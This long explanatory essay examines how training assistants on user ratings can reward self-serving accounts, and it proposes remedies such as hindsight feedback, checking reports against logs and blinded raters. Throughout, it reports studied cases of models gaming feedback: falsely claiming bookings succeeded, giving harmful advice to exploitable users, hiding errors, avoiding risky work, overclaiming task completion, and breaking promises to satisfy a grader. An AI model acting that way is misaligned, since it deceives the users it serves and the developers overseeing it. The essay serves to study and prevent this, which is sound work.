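Training can teach an assistant to accept blame even if it never works out that doing so raises its ratings. Suppose its closing messages after two similar failed searches happen to differ. In the first, it says that twelve letters went out late and that the user skipped four practice sessions, and the user gives it a 2. In the second, it says "I'm so sorry, I should have chosen better firms, and you did everything right", and gets a 4.

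The training algorithm compares each score with the average of 3, so the second message becomes more likely and the first less likely. If both start out equally likely and each round of training multiplies the odds of the second by 1.5, the second message's probability rises to 60% after one round, 88% after five and 98% after ten.

Real ratings vary for many other reasons, so small advantages take longer to detect. If ratings have a standard deviation of one star and one wording adds a tenth of a star over another, each wording needs about 800 ratings before the difference is twice its standard error. A popular service could collect those quickly.

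Meta's developers saw training favour a closing message in this way. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained a language model partly on the hearts that users can add to the Meta AI chatbot's replies. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so they trained a second model to predict hearts and used its predictions as part of the reward. When they gave the predictions more weight, users in a live test gave 28% more hearts, but the model's helpfulness scores fell. Optimising too strongly for hearts also led to repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart to close a conversation warmly, which may be why the second model came to favour goodbyes.

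Before this training, the predictor had looked very reliable. Across ten versions of the chatbot, none trained directly on hearts, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the number of hearts users gave. A predictor can therefore be accurate about existing models and still reward the wrong thing once a developer trains a model on its scores. The goodbyes did not assign credit or blame.

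### Excuses prepared in advance

An assistant can also prepare an excuse before anything goes wrong. Suppose it writes "this is a very hard market for bookkeepers" before sending the first letter. If no offer comes, the user already has an outside cause in mind. The failure is also less surprising, so by Weiner's account the user will search less hard for its cause. The warning also looks less like an excuse than it would two months later. If an offer does come, the assistant seems to have overcome an obstacle and may get extra credit.

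In the rating model, suppose the warning lowers w after a failure from 0.5 to 0.2, but also lowers the gain from every search by 0.1 because users would rather hear good news. Since the warning reduces the loss from each failure by 0.3, it raises the average gain only when the chance of failure is above one in three. With a 60% success rate, the average gain rises from 0.10 to 0.12, but with an 80% rate it falls from 0.30 to 0.26.

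With these numbers, training would teach the assistant to warn users about risky searches and be cheerful about easy ones, which is roughly what an honest assistant would do. A true warning is useful, since a bookkeeper who expects a slow search can take temporary work. But if users don't mind warnings, m is zero and a warning raises the expected rating on every search. The warning also needn't name the real obstacle. "This is a hard market" protects the assistant's rating just as well when the main risk is that the assistant knows little about bookkeeping. A developer could look for empty warnings by checking whether searches with a warning fail more often than those without one.

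In a related case, an agent learned to avoid a bad score instead of excusing it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe training Composer, the coding agent in the code editor Cursor, on its users' reactions, with a new version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Its editing rate fell until the developers noticed and changed the reward.

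Composer had also learned to send broken commands to its tools on tasks it was likely to fail, because the developers were discarding examples that contained such commands. An assistant that gets ratings only for finished job searches can similarly avoid low ratings by writing "let's give it a few more weeks" whenever a search is going badly.

Jackson and colleagues expect that as agents take on longer tasks, users will check in less often and, when they do, will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. If they are right, more developers will have ratings like those in this model.

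### What immediate ratings reward

Developers also have a safety reason to wait for the outcome, because ratings given earlier reward agents for looking successful. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed training on feedback from people who see only part of what an agent does. They distinguish how good events really were from how good they look to the evaluator. RLHF pushes the agent to improve the second, and they define two ways this can go wrong, each in comparison with the best possible agent:

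- **Deceptive inflation:** the evaluator overestimates the agent by more, and the agent looks better as a result.
- **Overjustification:** the evaluator underestimates the agent by less, but the agent really does worse.

In the paper's examples, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads only a log. In deceptive inflation, the agent may hide error messages so that a failed installation looks harmless. In overjustification, it may fill the log with details the evaluator doesn't want, to show that an installation worked when the log would otherwise contain little evidence of it. A job-search assistant could similarly delete rejection letters, or spend its time on progress reports instead of applications.

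Lang and colleagues proved that if the agent that looks best is not really among the best, and the best agent doesn't look best, then the agent that looks best must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log, and it covers only agents that affect what people see through what they do. The researchers deliberately left out agents that tell people how things turned out, such as one that manages someone's savings and falsely reports that they are growing.

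In one of the paper's mathematical examples, training leads the agent to hide bad luck and to reveal good luck even when doing so has a downside, because the evaluator scores how well things went, whatever the cause. If the user already knows the result and is judging who was responsible for it, the agent instead gains by pointing out bad luck and hiding good luck.

For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and got an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the assistant mentioned the error. Through training, the assistant learned to say the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had never tried, or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance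 by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying about the booking but did more to discourage the trip, which served as an excuse for a failure it never disclosed to the user. The researchers measured whether the assistant admitted the error, not whom it blamed.

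Another of their settings is closer to ratings given after an outcome. Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and then decided. Those who tried it had a good experience, which could raise their ratings of the assistant's later replies. The assistant learned to leave out the harms and nudge users towards trying it. But the researchers had built the good experience into the simulation, and they call the set-up unrealistic.

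Training can also teach an agent to treat users differently. In a therapy setting, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the simulated users reward harmful advice. The assistant learned to give harmful advice to those users and behaved well with the rest. An assistant could learn to assign blame just as selectively. If some users, perhaps including depressed ones, readily accept that a failure was their fault, blaming them might give a w of 0.1 and an m of −0.1. The change from the neutral rating would then be −0.2, which is better than blaming luck. Averages across the whole service would barely show this pattern.

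Reading the agent's reasoning might not reveal the problem. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even though they had not trained it with written reasoning. An assistant that had learned to apologise might similarly give plausible reasons why each failure was its fault.

### Rating with hindsight

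In *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed hindsight feedback as a remedy. The evaluator sees what the agent's advice led to, in reality or in simulation, before giving feedback.

They argue that an immediate rating reflects the user's prediction of how well the advice will work, and the advice itself affects that prediction. In the rating model, the user's expectation replaces v. If the real success rate is 60%, an accurate user expects an average v of 0.2, which adds 0.10 to the rating when w is 0.5. If the assistant convinces the user that success is 90% likely, the expected v is 0.8, which adds 0.40. Training on immediate ratings therefore rewards the assistant for making users too optimistic.

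If users see the outcome before rating the assistant, it no longer gains from exaggerating. Waiting for real outcomes can be slow, and letting people suffer bad ones is unethical, so Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate the user's choice and its consequences. Even if the simulator is imperfect, the assistant can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating, as long as the simulator works out the consequences of the user's choice without seeing what the assistant claimed.

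The researchers tested this in three advice settings: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. In each, a user with one firm requirement chose among three options, and only the chatbot could see the full list of features. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, while the larger Llama-3.1-70B served as the user, the evaluator and the simulator. The researchers scored how well each choice served the user, giving −1 for an option that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable option scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

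Training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction and harmed users. In one run with Llama-2-7B in the shopping setting, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the benefit to users fell to −0.71. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was 0.41 and the benefit was 0.18. The benefit was still positive, at 0.12, when the small chatbot model also served as the simulator, although its simulated outcomes were less accurate.

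For example, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended one for $1,010 and said it had 8K, although the product details didn't specify the resolution. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended one for $1,438 that had 8K.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants chose whether to buy, rated the chatbot, learned whether the product met their requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

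| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the user, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before the outcome, people rated the two chatbots about equally, so an immediate rating would not have shown which one was misleading them. Afterwards, the misleading chatbot's rating fell by more than a star. This is good evidence that hindsight feedback reduces false optimism, at least in simple purchases. The participants were buying imaginary products in a five-minute study, and the chatbots' training had used simulated feedback.

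Hindsight can also mislead raters when it shows only part of what happened. Another simulated customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model had them and left out a suitable one at $770. After the purchase, the customer learned that the dishwasher met the requirement but not that a cheaper one did too. A bookkeeper who gets an acceptable job may similarly never learn about better ones the assistant overlooked.

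Real users' opinions seem to change with time. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (*Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, 2026) built a browser extension that asked eight people to rate chatbot conversations, then asked again when a related email suggested that they might have acted on the advice. The second rating came 44 hours later on average. Among 71 pairs of ratings, trust changed in 40 and fell in 32 of those. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's answer, then learned that the policy was no longer in force.

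The fall in trust was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and trust was one of several qualities the researchers tested, so this is weak evidence of a general decline. Most of the conversations were about homework. The study does show that developers could collect delayed ratings in everyday use, though the researchers didn't train a model on them.

### An agent that comments before the rating

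In Liang and colleagues' method, the chatbot gives advice, the user acts, the outcome appears, and the evaluator gives feedback. The chatbot writes nothing between the outcome and the feedback. The cause is also usually obvious. For example, if the chatbot said that a television had 8K and it doesn't, the customer knows the chatbot is at fault.

A job-search assistant would probably write to the user about the result, and the cause would be much less clear. A user who gives a rating after the outcome knows what happened but still has to judge why. Rating in hindsight stops the assistant from inflating expectations of the outcome, but the assistant can still influence what the user believes caused it and make its message pleasant.

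In the example with invented numbers, false optimism raised the average gain from 0.10 to 0.40 under immediate ratings. Collecting ratings after the outcome brings the gain back to 0.10. If the assistant can then write self-serving accounts that give it 0.8 of the responsibility for successes and 0.2 for failures, the gain returns to 0.40.

The argument for hindsight is also weaker when the agent comments on the result. It depends on the evaluator seeing evidence that is separate from what the agent says, and the comment becomes part of that evidence. Making the simulated outcome more accurate wouldn't help, because the user could know exactly what happened and still accept a wrong explanation of why.

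Hindsight would still limit what an assistant could falsely claim. It can't take credit for a job offer that never came, and a user who can see the late dates on the letters may reject a story about bad luck. A false account given after the outcome can't lead the user into the original bad choice, as a false promise can, but it can affect the next one. For example, a bookkeeper who blames a hiring freeze for the assistant's missed deadlines may use the assistant again.

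### The price of candour

The size of m matters a great deal here. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, give a rough idea of how much approval an assistant might lose by being candid. They used GPT-5.4-mini to create four versions of an assistant. They told one to put accuracy ahead of agreement and to keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. They told two others to flatter users, one mildly and one strongly. The fourth had no special instructions.

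The first test measured how well each version kept to the right answer when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong one. The accuracy-first version gave the right answer in the end 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the strongly flattering one. On a general knowledge test without pressure, all four versions did about equally well.

In a separate experiment, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one version. They rated the accuracy-first version lower than all the others for respect and satisfaction, and lower than the ordinary version for trust. Its average satisfaction rating was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version. After adjustment for other differences, the gap was 0.64 stars. One unit in the rating model is two stars, so this gap is equivalent to an m of about −0.32, not far from the −0.4 assumed for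 blaming the user.

The comparison is only rough because participants were discussing their opinions and had no result to explain. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so their results don't show whether people would prefer a wrong answer to a right one. The accuracy-first instructions may have changed the assistant's tone as well as how often it disagreed. If tone explains the gap, an assistant might be able to deliver the same bad news and lose less approval.

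People did not rate either flattering version significantly higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated views in more than 70% of cases on standard tests. This suggests that m levels off, possibly near the ordinary version's level of flattery, and that training on approval might not produce ever more lavish apologies.

In a third experiment, 198 people revised emails using feedback from one of the four versions. The quality of the final emails didn't differ detectably between versions. In a case like that, collecting ratings after the outcome wouldn't help the candid assistant, because its users would get equally good results but less pleasant messages.

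### From a habit to a target

So far, training has only made certain messages more common. It might also teach a model to work out what its grader wants and then do that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, which aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

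A model that serves its users behaves the same as one that serves its grader whenever the grader rewards what users want. To tell them apart, the researchers gave the models false beliefs by training two copies of each version on invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described only these preferences, not how models behave, so the copies couldn't imitate what they had read.

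In one test, each copy had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, although the task couldn't be finished without that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. The researchers found a similar upward trend across 14 coding evaluations, most clearly when the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. These evaluations tested harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks.

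An assistant with this tendency would be harder to check than one that had learned to favour a particular apology. If it believed that a developer's test rewarded accurate accounts, it might give accurate accounts in the test and pleasant ones to users. It could also change its accounts as soon as it learned that users had started to reward something else, without more training.

These results come mostly from coding tasks, with an automated grader and a model that had no safety training, so they may not apply to a finished assistant that talks to customers. They also involve a conflict between satisfying the grader and serving the user. With retrospective ratings, the user is the grader, and the conflict is between what users rate highly and what would help them. A bookkeeper might give five stars to a reply that says "you did everything right" and still need to hear about the skipped practice.

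None of these experiments trained an agent on ratings given after both the outcome and the agent's own account of it, and then measured whom the agent credited or blamed. The ratings in Liang and colleagues' work came closest to this kind, but their chatbot never explained a result. The prediction that such training would encourage self-serving accounts or false self-blame therefore rests on the rating model and on separate evidence for its parts. None of these studies established how large the effect would be or which of the two an agent would learn.

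## Ratings and training that separate the result from the agent's account

An assistant that writes to the user just before the rating can raise its score by changing how responsible the user thinks it is for the result, or by being pleasant. A developer can try to prevent both by changing the rating question, the training reward, or who reads the assistant's account before scoring.

### Separate scores for the work and the result

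A developer could ask users "Did you get a job?" and "How well did the assistant do its part?" as separate questions. If the developer trains only on the second answer, a hiring freeze should no longer lower the assistant's reward.

Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, examined whether such scores differ in practice, using 8,880 customer-support contacts at a consumer-goods firm. Customers had rated only 537 of them, so the researchers used the language model GPT-4.1 to score every transcript. It estimated, from 1 to 5, the customer's effort and their satisfaction with the agent, the outcome, the product and the contact as a whole. The researchers instructed it to give a skilled agent a good score even if the agent couldn't fix a defective product.

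The model's overall score had a correlation of 0.65 with the ratings customers gave in the chat, and its agent and outcome scores each had a correlation of 0.64 with those ratings. But the agent and outcome scores also had a correlation of 0.84 with each other, and combining all the scores predicted customers' ratings no better than the overall score alone. Still, in 4.8% of contacts, the model gave the agent a high score and the product a low one.

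Hong and Potteiger, whose company's software produced the scores, note that some of the overlap may be real, since a contact that goes well tends to go well in every respect. The rest may come from one model keeping its answers consistent. They also read the 83 chats in which the model's overall score and the customer's rating differed by at least two points. In 23, the model overrated a polished conversation that left the customer's task unfinished. In another 29, it underrated a conversation that didn't solve the problem but still pleased the customer, often by passing the problem to someone who could help.

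In 92 cases, customers also answered separate survey questions, such as whether the problem had been solved and how easy the contact had been. None of the questions was about the agent's handling, so the study doesn't show how well people can separate that from the result. A bookkeeper who fills in both parts after reading the assistant's explanation will almost certainly know whether an offer came, but the explanation influences their answer to "how well did the assistant do its part?" Someone who knows about the twelve late letters might answer 2, while someone who has read only about the hiring freeze might answer 4. Splitting the rating can take luck out of the conduct score, but the assistant can still influence that score. A pleasant message could also raise both scores.

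The wording of the conduct question matters too. GPT-4.1's instructions listed "ownership" among the qualities of a good agent, and an assistant can show ownership by apologising for the user's mistake.

A program, rather than the user, could score the agent's conduct. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes one for agents that carry out tasks on websites. A language model writes the scoring criteria for the task before it sees what the agent did. The program then gives a conduct score from 0 to 1 and a separate yes or no for the result. It doesn't lower the conduct score for obstacles outside the agent's control, and it gives screenshots more weight than the agent's claims. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page therefore gets full marks for conduct and a "no" for the result.

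On 140 tasks, this program accepted only 1% of the results that human experts had marked as failures, compared with 22% and 45% for two earlier programs. But it also rejected 32% of the results the experts had marked as successes. In a second set of tasks, both the program and the human raters agreed less about conduct, meaning how well an agent worked, than about results. Conduct seems harder to judge, even for people who can see every step.

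### Training a model to report what influenced it

A developer can also reward true accounts directly. ReTAS did this for failures with a known cause. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) used a method called CREDIT to reward true accounts of what influenced a model's own answers. For example, if a user asks a trivia question and adds, "I think it's Lisbon," a model that answers "Lisbon" may have already known the answer or may have followed the user.

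To test whether the user's suggestion had influenced the model's answer, the researchers removed the suggestion and asked the question four more times. If the model had originally given a different answer from the one suggested, they counted the suggestion as not influential. If it had given the suggested answer, they counted the suggestion as influential when the model gave that answer at most once without it, and as not influential when the model gave it three or four times. They left out cases where the model gave it exactly twice. An accurate model would credit the user only when the suggestion was influential.

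The researchers first tested eleven leading models, without any special training, on 1,708 questions. Nine of the models acknowledged an influential suggestion only 1–31% of the time. GPT-5 mini did so 71% of the time, but it also credited the user in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference.

CREDIT then trained smaller models on their own replies, after rewriting the closing line that stated what the answer relied on to match the result of the removal test. It left the reasoning and the answer unchanged. "Balanced accuracy" in the table is the average of the share of influential suggestions the model credited and the share of other suggestions it left uncredited, so guessing scores 0.50.

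| Model | Balanced accuracy | Influential suggestions left out | Other suggestions wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49, then 0.86 | 100%, then 14% | 1%, then 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80, then 0.90 | 19%, then 6% | 21%, then 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.60, then 0.87 | 66%, then 7% | 14%, then 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 0.62, then 0.85 | 56%, then 19% | 19%, then 12% |

When the researchers shuffled the closing lines between examples, Qwen3-8B stayed at 0.50, so it had needed correct labels, not just practice at writing the line. After the model was trained to admit the influence in its reasoning, accuracy was 0.74 in the reasoning but still 0.50 in the final answer, so a user who read only the final answer would have gained nothing.

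The accuracy figures in the table are less impressive than they look, because a crude rule that credits the user whenever the answer matches the suggestion scores between 0.76 and 0.89. The rule does well because models seldom give a suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced them. Training produced a real but smaller improvement on the harder test, which includes only answers that match the suggestion. The three main models' scores on that test rose from between 0.49 and 0.68 to between 0.74 and 0.82.

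Training a model to credit one source also did not always help it credit others. A Qwen3-8B trained only on users' suggestions got worse at crediting a search tool, and its score fell from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on four kinds of information raised that score to 0.84 but hardly helped the model credit notes in its standing instructions. An assistant trained to credit the bookkeeper's ideas might therefore still fail to credit a friend's recommendation.

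The removal test works because a developer can run a model again without the suggestion. The developer could test many of an assistant's decisions the same way, for instance by deleting the 50-staff limit from the conversation and seeing which firms the assistant chooses. COTRACE can't show this because it records only where the limit came from. But nobody can rerun the spring with the twelve letters sent on time, and a job offer, unlike a model's answer to a trivia question, also depends on what employers did after the letters arrived.

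A developer with many users could at least estimate the average effect of sending letters late. If letters sent on time get a reply 5% of the time and similar late letters 1% of the time, sending twelve letters late means about half a reply fewer on average (12 × 0.04 = 0.48). The assistant could tell the bookkeeper this, but not whether this particular search would have gone differently. The estimate would also be wrong if the assistant tended to run late on the most difficult applications.

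Removing one cause at a time can also miss causes. If the hiring freeze and the late letters would each have prevented an offer on their own, removing either one changes nothing, so neither would count as influential under the test. Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, each has a responsibility of one half. A developer would need a rule of that kind before labelling accounts of outcomes as true or false.

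The labels in CREDIT come from reruns, so the training doesn't reward pleasing the user. The researchers didn't test whether the improvement would last through later training on users' ratings.

### Checking the account against the log

Agents that write software leave detailed logs, which makes their reports easier to check than most. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real sessions with the records of the work. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond them. They also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, and 7% gave a cause the agent hadn't established. One agent reported that a particular audio component was producing silence, when the evidence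 only suggested that it might be.

A developer who can check only some of the agents' reports should probably start with those that claim success. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59–96% of these incomplete runs ended with a report that claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which agents build other agents, all nine unsupported final reports claimed completion, while the records contradicted none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. But an agent can truthfully admit a failure and still give the wrong reason for it, and admissions might become less reliable if training rewarded them.

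Language models can do much of the checking. Yang and colleagues built a checker on GPT-6 Astra that found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found only 60% when it was just asked to look for unfaithful claims. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026). A human reader rejected 63 of 99 claims by coding agents, and the model accepted 37 of those 63.

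Even a perfect checker can't go beyond the log. Yang and colleagues set aside 56 further admitted claims because the records couldn't settle what was wrong with them. A job-search log would contain the letters and their dates, but not what happened in the interview or why a firm said no, so it would contain evidence of the assistant's mistakes more often than the user's. If training penalised every claim the log didn't support, the assistant would learn to admit the letters were late but leave out the interview, and so to blame only itself.

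Penalising only false claims has a related problem, which Yang and colleagues point out: it favours saying less. They propose comparing an overstated, an accurate and an over-cautious report of the same work. The score for the work should be identical for all three, while the score for reporting should favour the accurate one. For a job search, the developer could add a point for each recorded cause that the account names, subtract a point for each claim the record contradicts, and give nothing for a guess that the assistant labels as a guess. Suppose the record shows twelve late letters and four skipped practice sessions:

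| Account | Score |
|---|---|
| "No offer came this time." | 0 |
| "I sent twelve letters late. You did everything right." | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| "I sent twelve letters late." | 1 |
| "I sent twelve letters late, and you skipped four practice sessions." | 2 |

This rewards the assistant for telling the bookkeeper something useful but unwelcome. The developer would have to keep the user's reaction to the message out of the score, or mentioning the practice could lower the assistant's score overall. The checker also has to be hard to fool, since an agent trained against its scores may learn to exploit its weaknesses.

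### Raters who have not read the account

Medical researchers often don't tell the person judging a patient's recovery which treatment the patient had. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, pooled three studies of 83 trials that allowed a comparison, within the same trial, between assessors who knew the treatment and blinded assessors, who didn't. Treatments looked better to the assessors who knew. The difference was modest. If blinded assessors' ratings showed a treatment reducing the odds of a bad outcome by 20%, it would seem to reduce them by about 31% in the ratings of assessors who knew.

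*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, another review, found almost no difference when it combined all outcomes, but a marked difference for outcomes that required judgment. By analogy, hiding the assistant's account should matter little when raters record whether an offer came, and more when they rate how well the assistant worked.

Hiding the agent's account isn't enough to make automated raters reliable. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents that sometimes announced refunds or bookings that didn't exist. Five language models tried to tell these false successes from real ones. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the false one about 58% of the time after reading the whole conversation, and 64% with the closing message removed. With everything the agent wrote removed, the best figure was 61%. Guessing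 would give 50%, so these raters mainly lacked reliable evidence of the result or failed to use what they had.

Giving raters evidence isn't enough either. They also seem to need to see it without the agent's conclusion. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a model checked a database and found strong evidence that an agent had succeeded, but deferred to an expert after reading that the expert considered the run a failure. Similarly, in Arslan's supply-chain experiment, auditing models became more accurate after he deleted the agents' wrong guesses about where a defect had started.

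Hiding the assistant's account from raters can also hide true information. The note "skipped because the advert requires a certificate you don't have" may be the only sign that the assistant left out a firm on purpose. The developer could show raters the notes written during the search and hide only what the assistant wrote after learning the result. Outside raters may still judge differently from users, as onlookers did in the bank stories.

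The app could collect the user's rating before the assistant explains the result. It would announce that the search has ended, ask for the rating, and only then show the assistant's account. Liang and colleagues' hindsight simulation uses the same order. Mentioning the skipped practice in that account then wouldn't lower the rating. But the assistant's messages over the previous two months could still prepare an excuse, and a user who hasn't yet heard about the late letters couldn't factor them into the rating. The explanation would also need its own reward, such as the points for accuracy above.

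### A randomised test of the closing message

The value of these precautions depends on how much a closing message changes ratings. A developer could measure this by randomly assigning different messages to users whose searches ended the same way.

The developer would first group finished searches by result and by the causes in the log. Each group should also contain only users who had the same choice about sharing the work, because choice may affect how much blame they accept. Within each group, a random draw would decide which message a user reads:

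| What the message mentions | After no offer | After an offer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the result | "The search ended without an offer." | "The search ended with an offer." |
| The assistant | "I sent twelve letters late." | "My letters got you two interviews." |
| The user | "You skipped four practice sessions." | "Your second interview won the offer." |
| Outside causes | "Local firms cut hiring in March." | "Local firms were short of bookkeepers." |
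| All of these | All three causes | All three causes |

The developer should use only statements that are true of the user's search, so that the messages differ in what they leave out. Everyone should get the full account after the rating, because a true but partial message can mislead. Testing false accounts would require paid volunteers, a staged task with a known cause and a debriefing. Half the users could get a warm version of their message and half a plain one, to help separate the effects of tone and content.

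Each user would then rate the assistant from one to five and score how responsible the assistant, the user and outside causes were, each on a separate scale from 0 to 100. With separate scales, a user can raise one score without lowering another. The assistant's share of responsibility is its score divided by the sum of the three. Half the users should answer the responsibility questions first, in case thinking about blame changes the rating.

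The main comparison is between each message and the one that gives only the result. If ratings have a standard deviation of one star, about 400 ratings per message would be enough to detect a difference of 0.2 stars four times out of five. At the 6% response rate in Hong and Potteiger's data, getting that many ratings would require sending each message to nearly 6,700 users.

The developer also has to compare how many users respond to each message. Suppose half of all users would give a 4 and the other half a 2, for an average of 3. A message that led half of the unhappy users to skip the form would raise the average to 3.3 without changing anyone's opinion.

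After a failed search, the results could mean the following:

| Assistant's responsibility share | Rating | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | The message shifts responsibility away from the assistant, and the rating benefits |
| Stays the same | Rises | Users like the message, but it doesn't change whom they hold responsible |
| Rises | Rises | Users accept the confession and reward it |
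| Changes | Stays the same | The message changes beliefs without affecting the rating, or its content and tone cancel out |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | Any effect is probably too small for the test to detect |

If the responsibility share falls, showing users the log beside the message might help. If only the rating rises, it would be better to collect the rating before users see the message. Checking confessions against the log would be especially important if agents are rewarded for confessing.

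Comparing the ratings of the full account and the best-rated partial one shows whether users penalise honesty, and by how much. If "I sent twelve letters late" averages 3.5 stars and the full account 3.2, training on these ratings would reward the assistant with an extra 0.3 stars for leaving out the practice and the freeze. If the full account is rated highest, training would reward honesty, at least among these five messages.

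A developer who trains an assistant on a second model's predictions of users' ratings should give that model the same messages. Because the assistant learns from the predictions, it could learn to apologise for everything even if real users preferred the full account.
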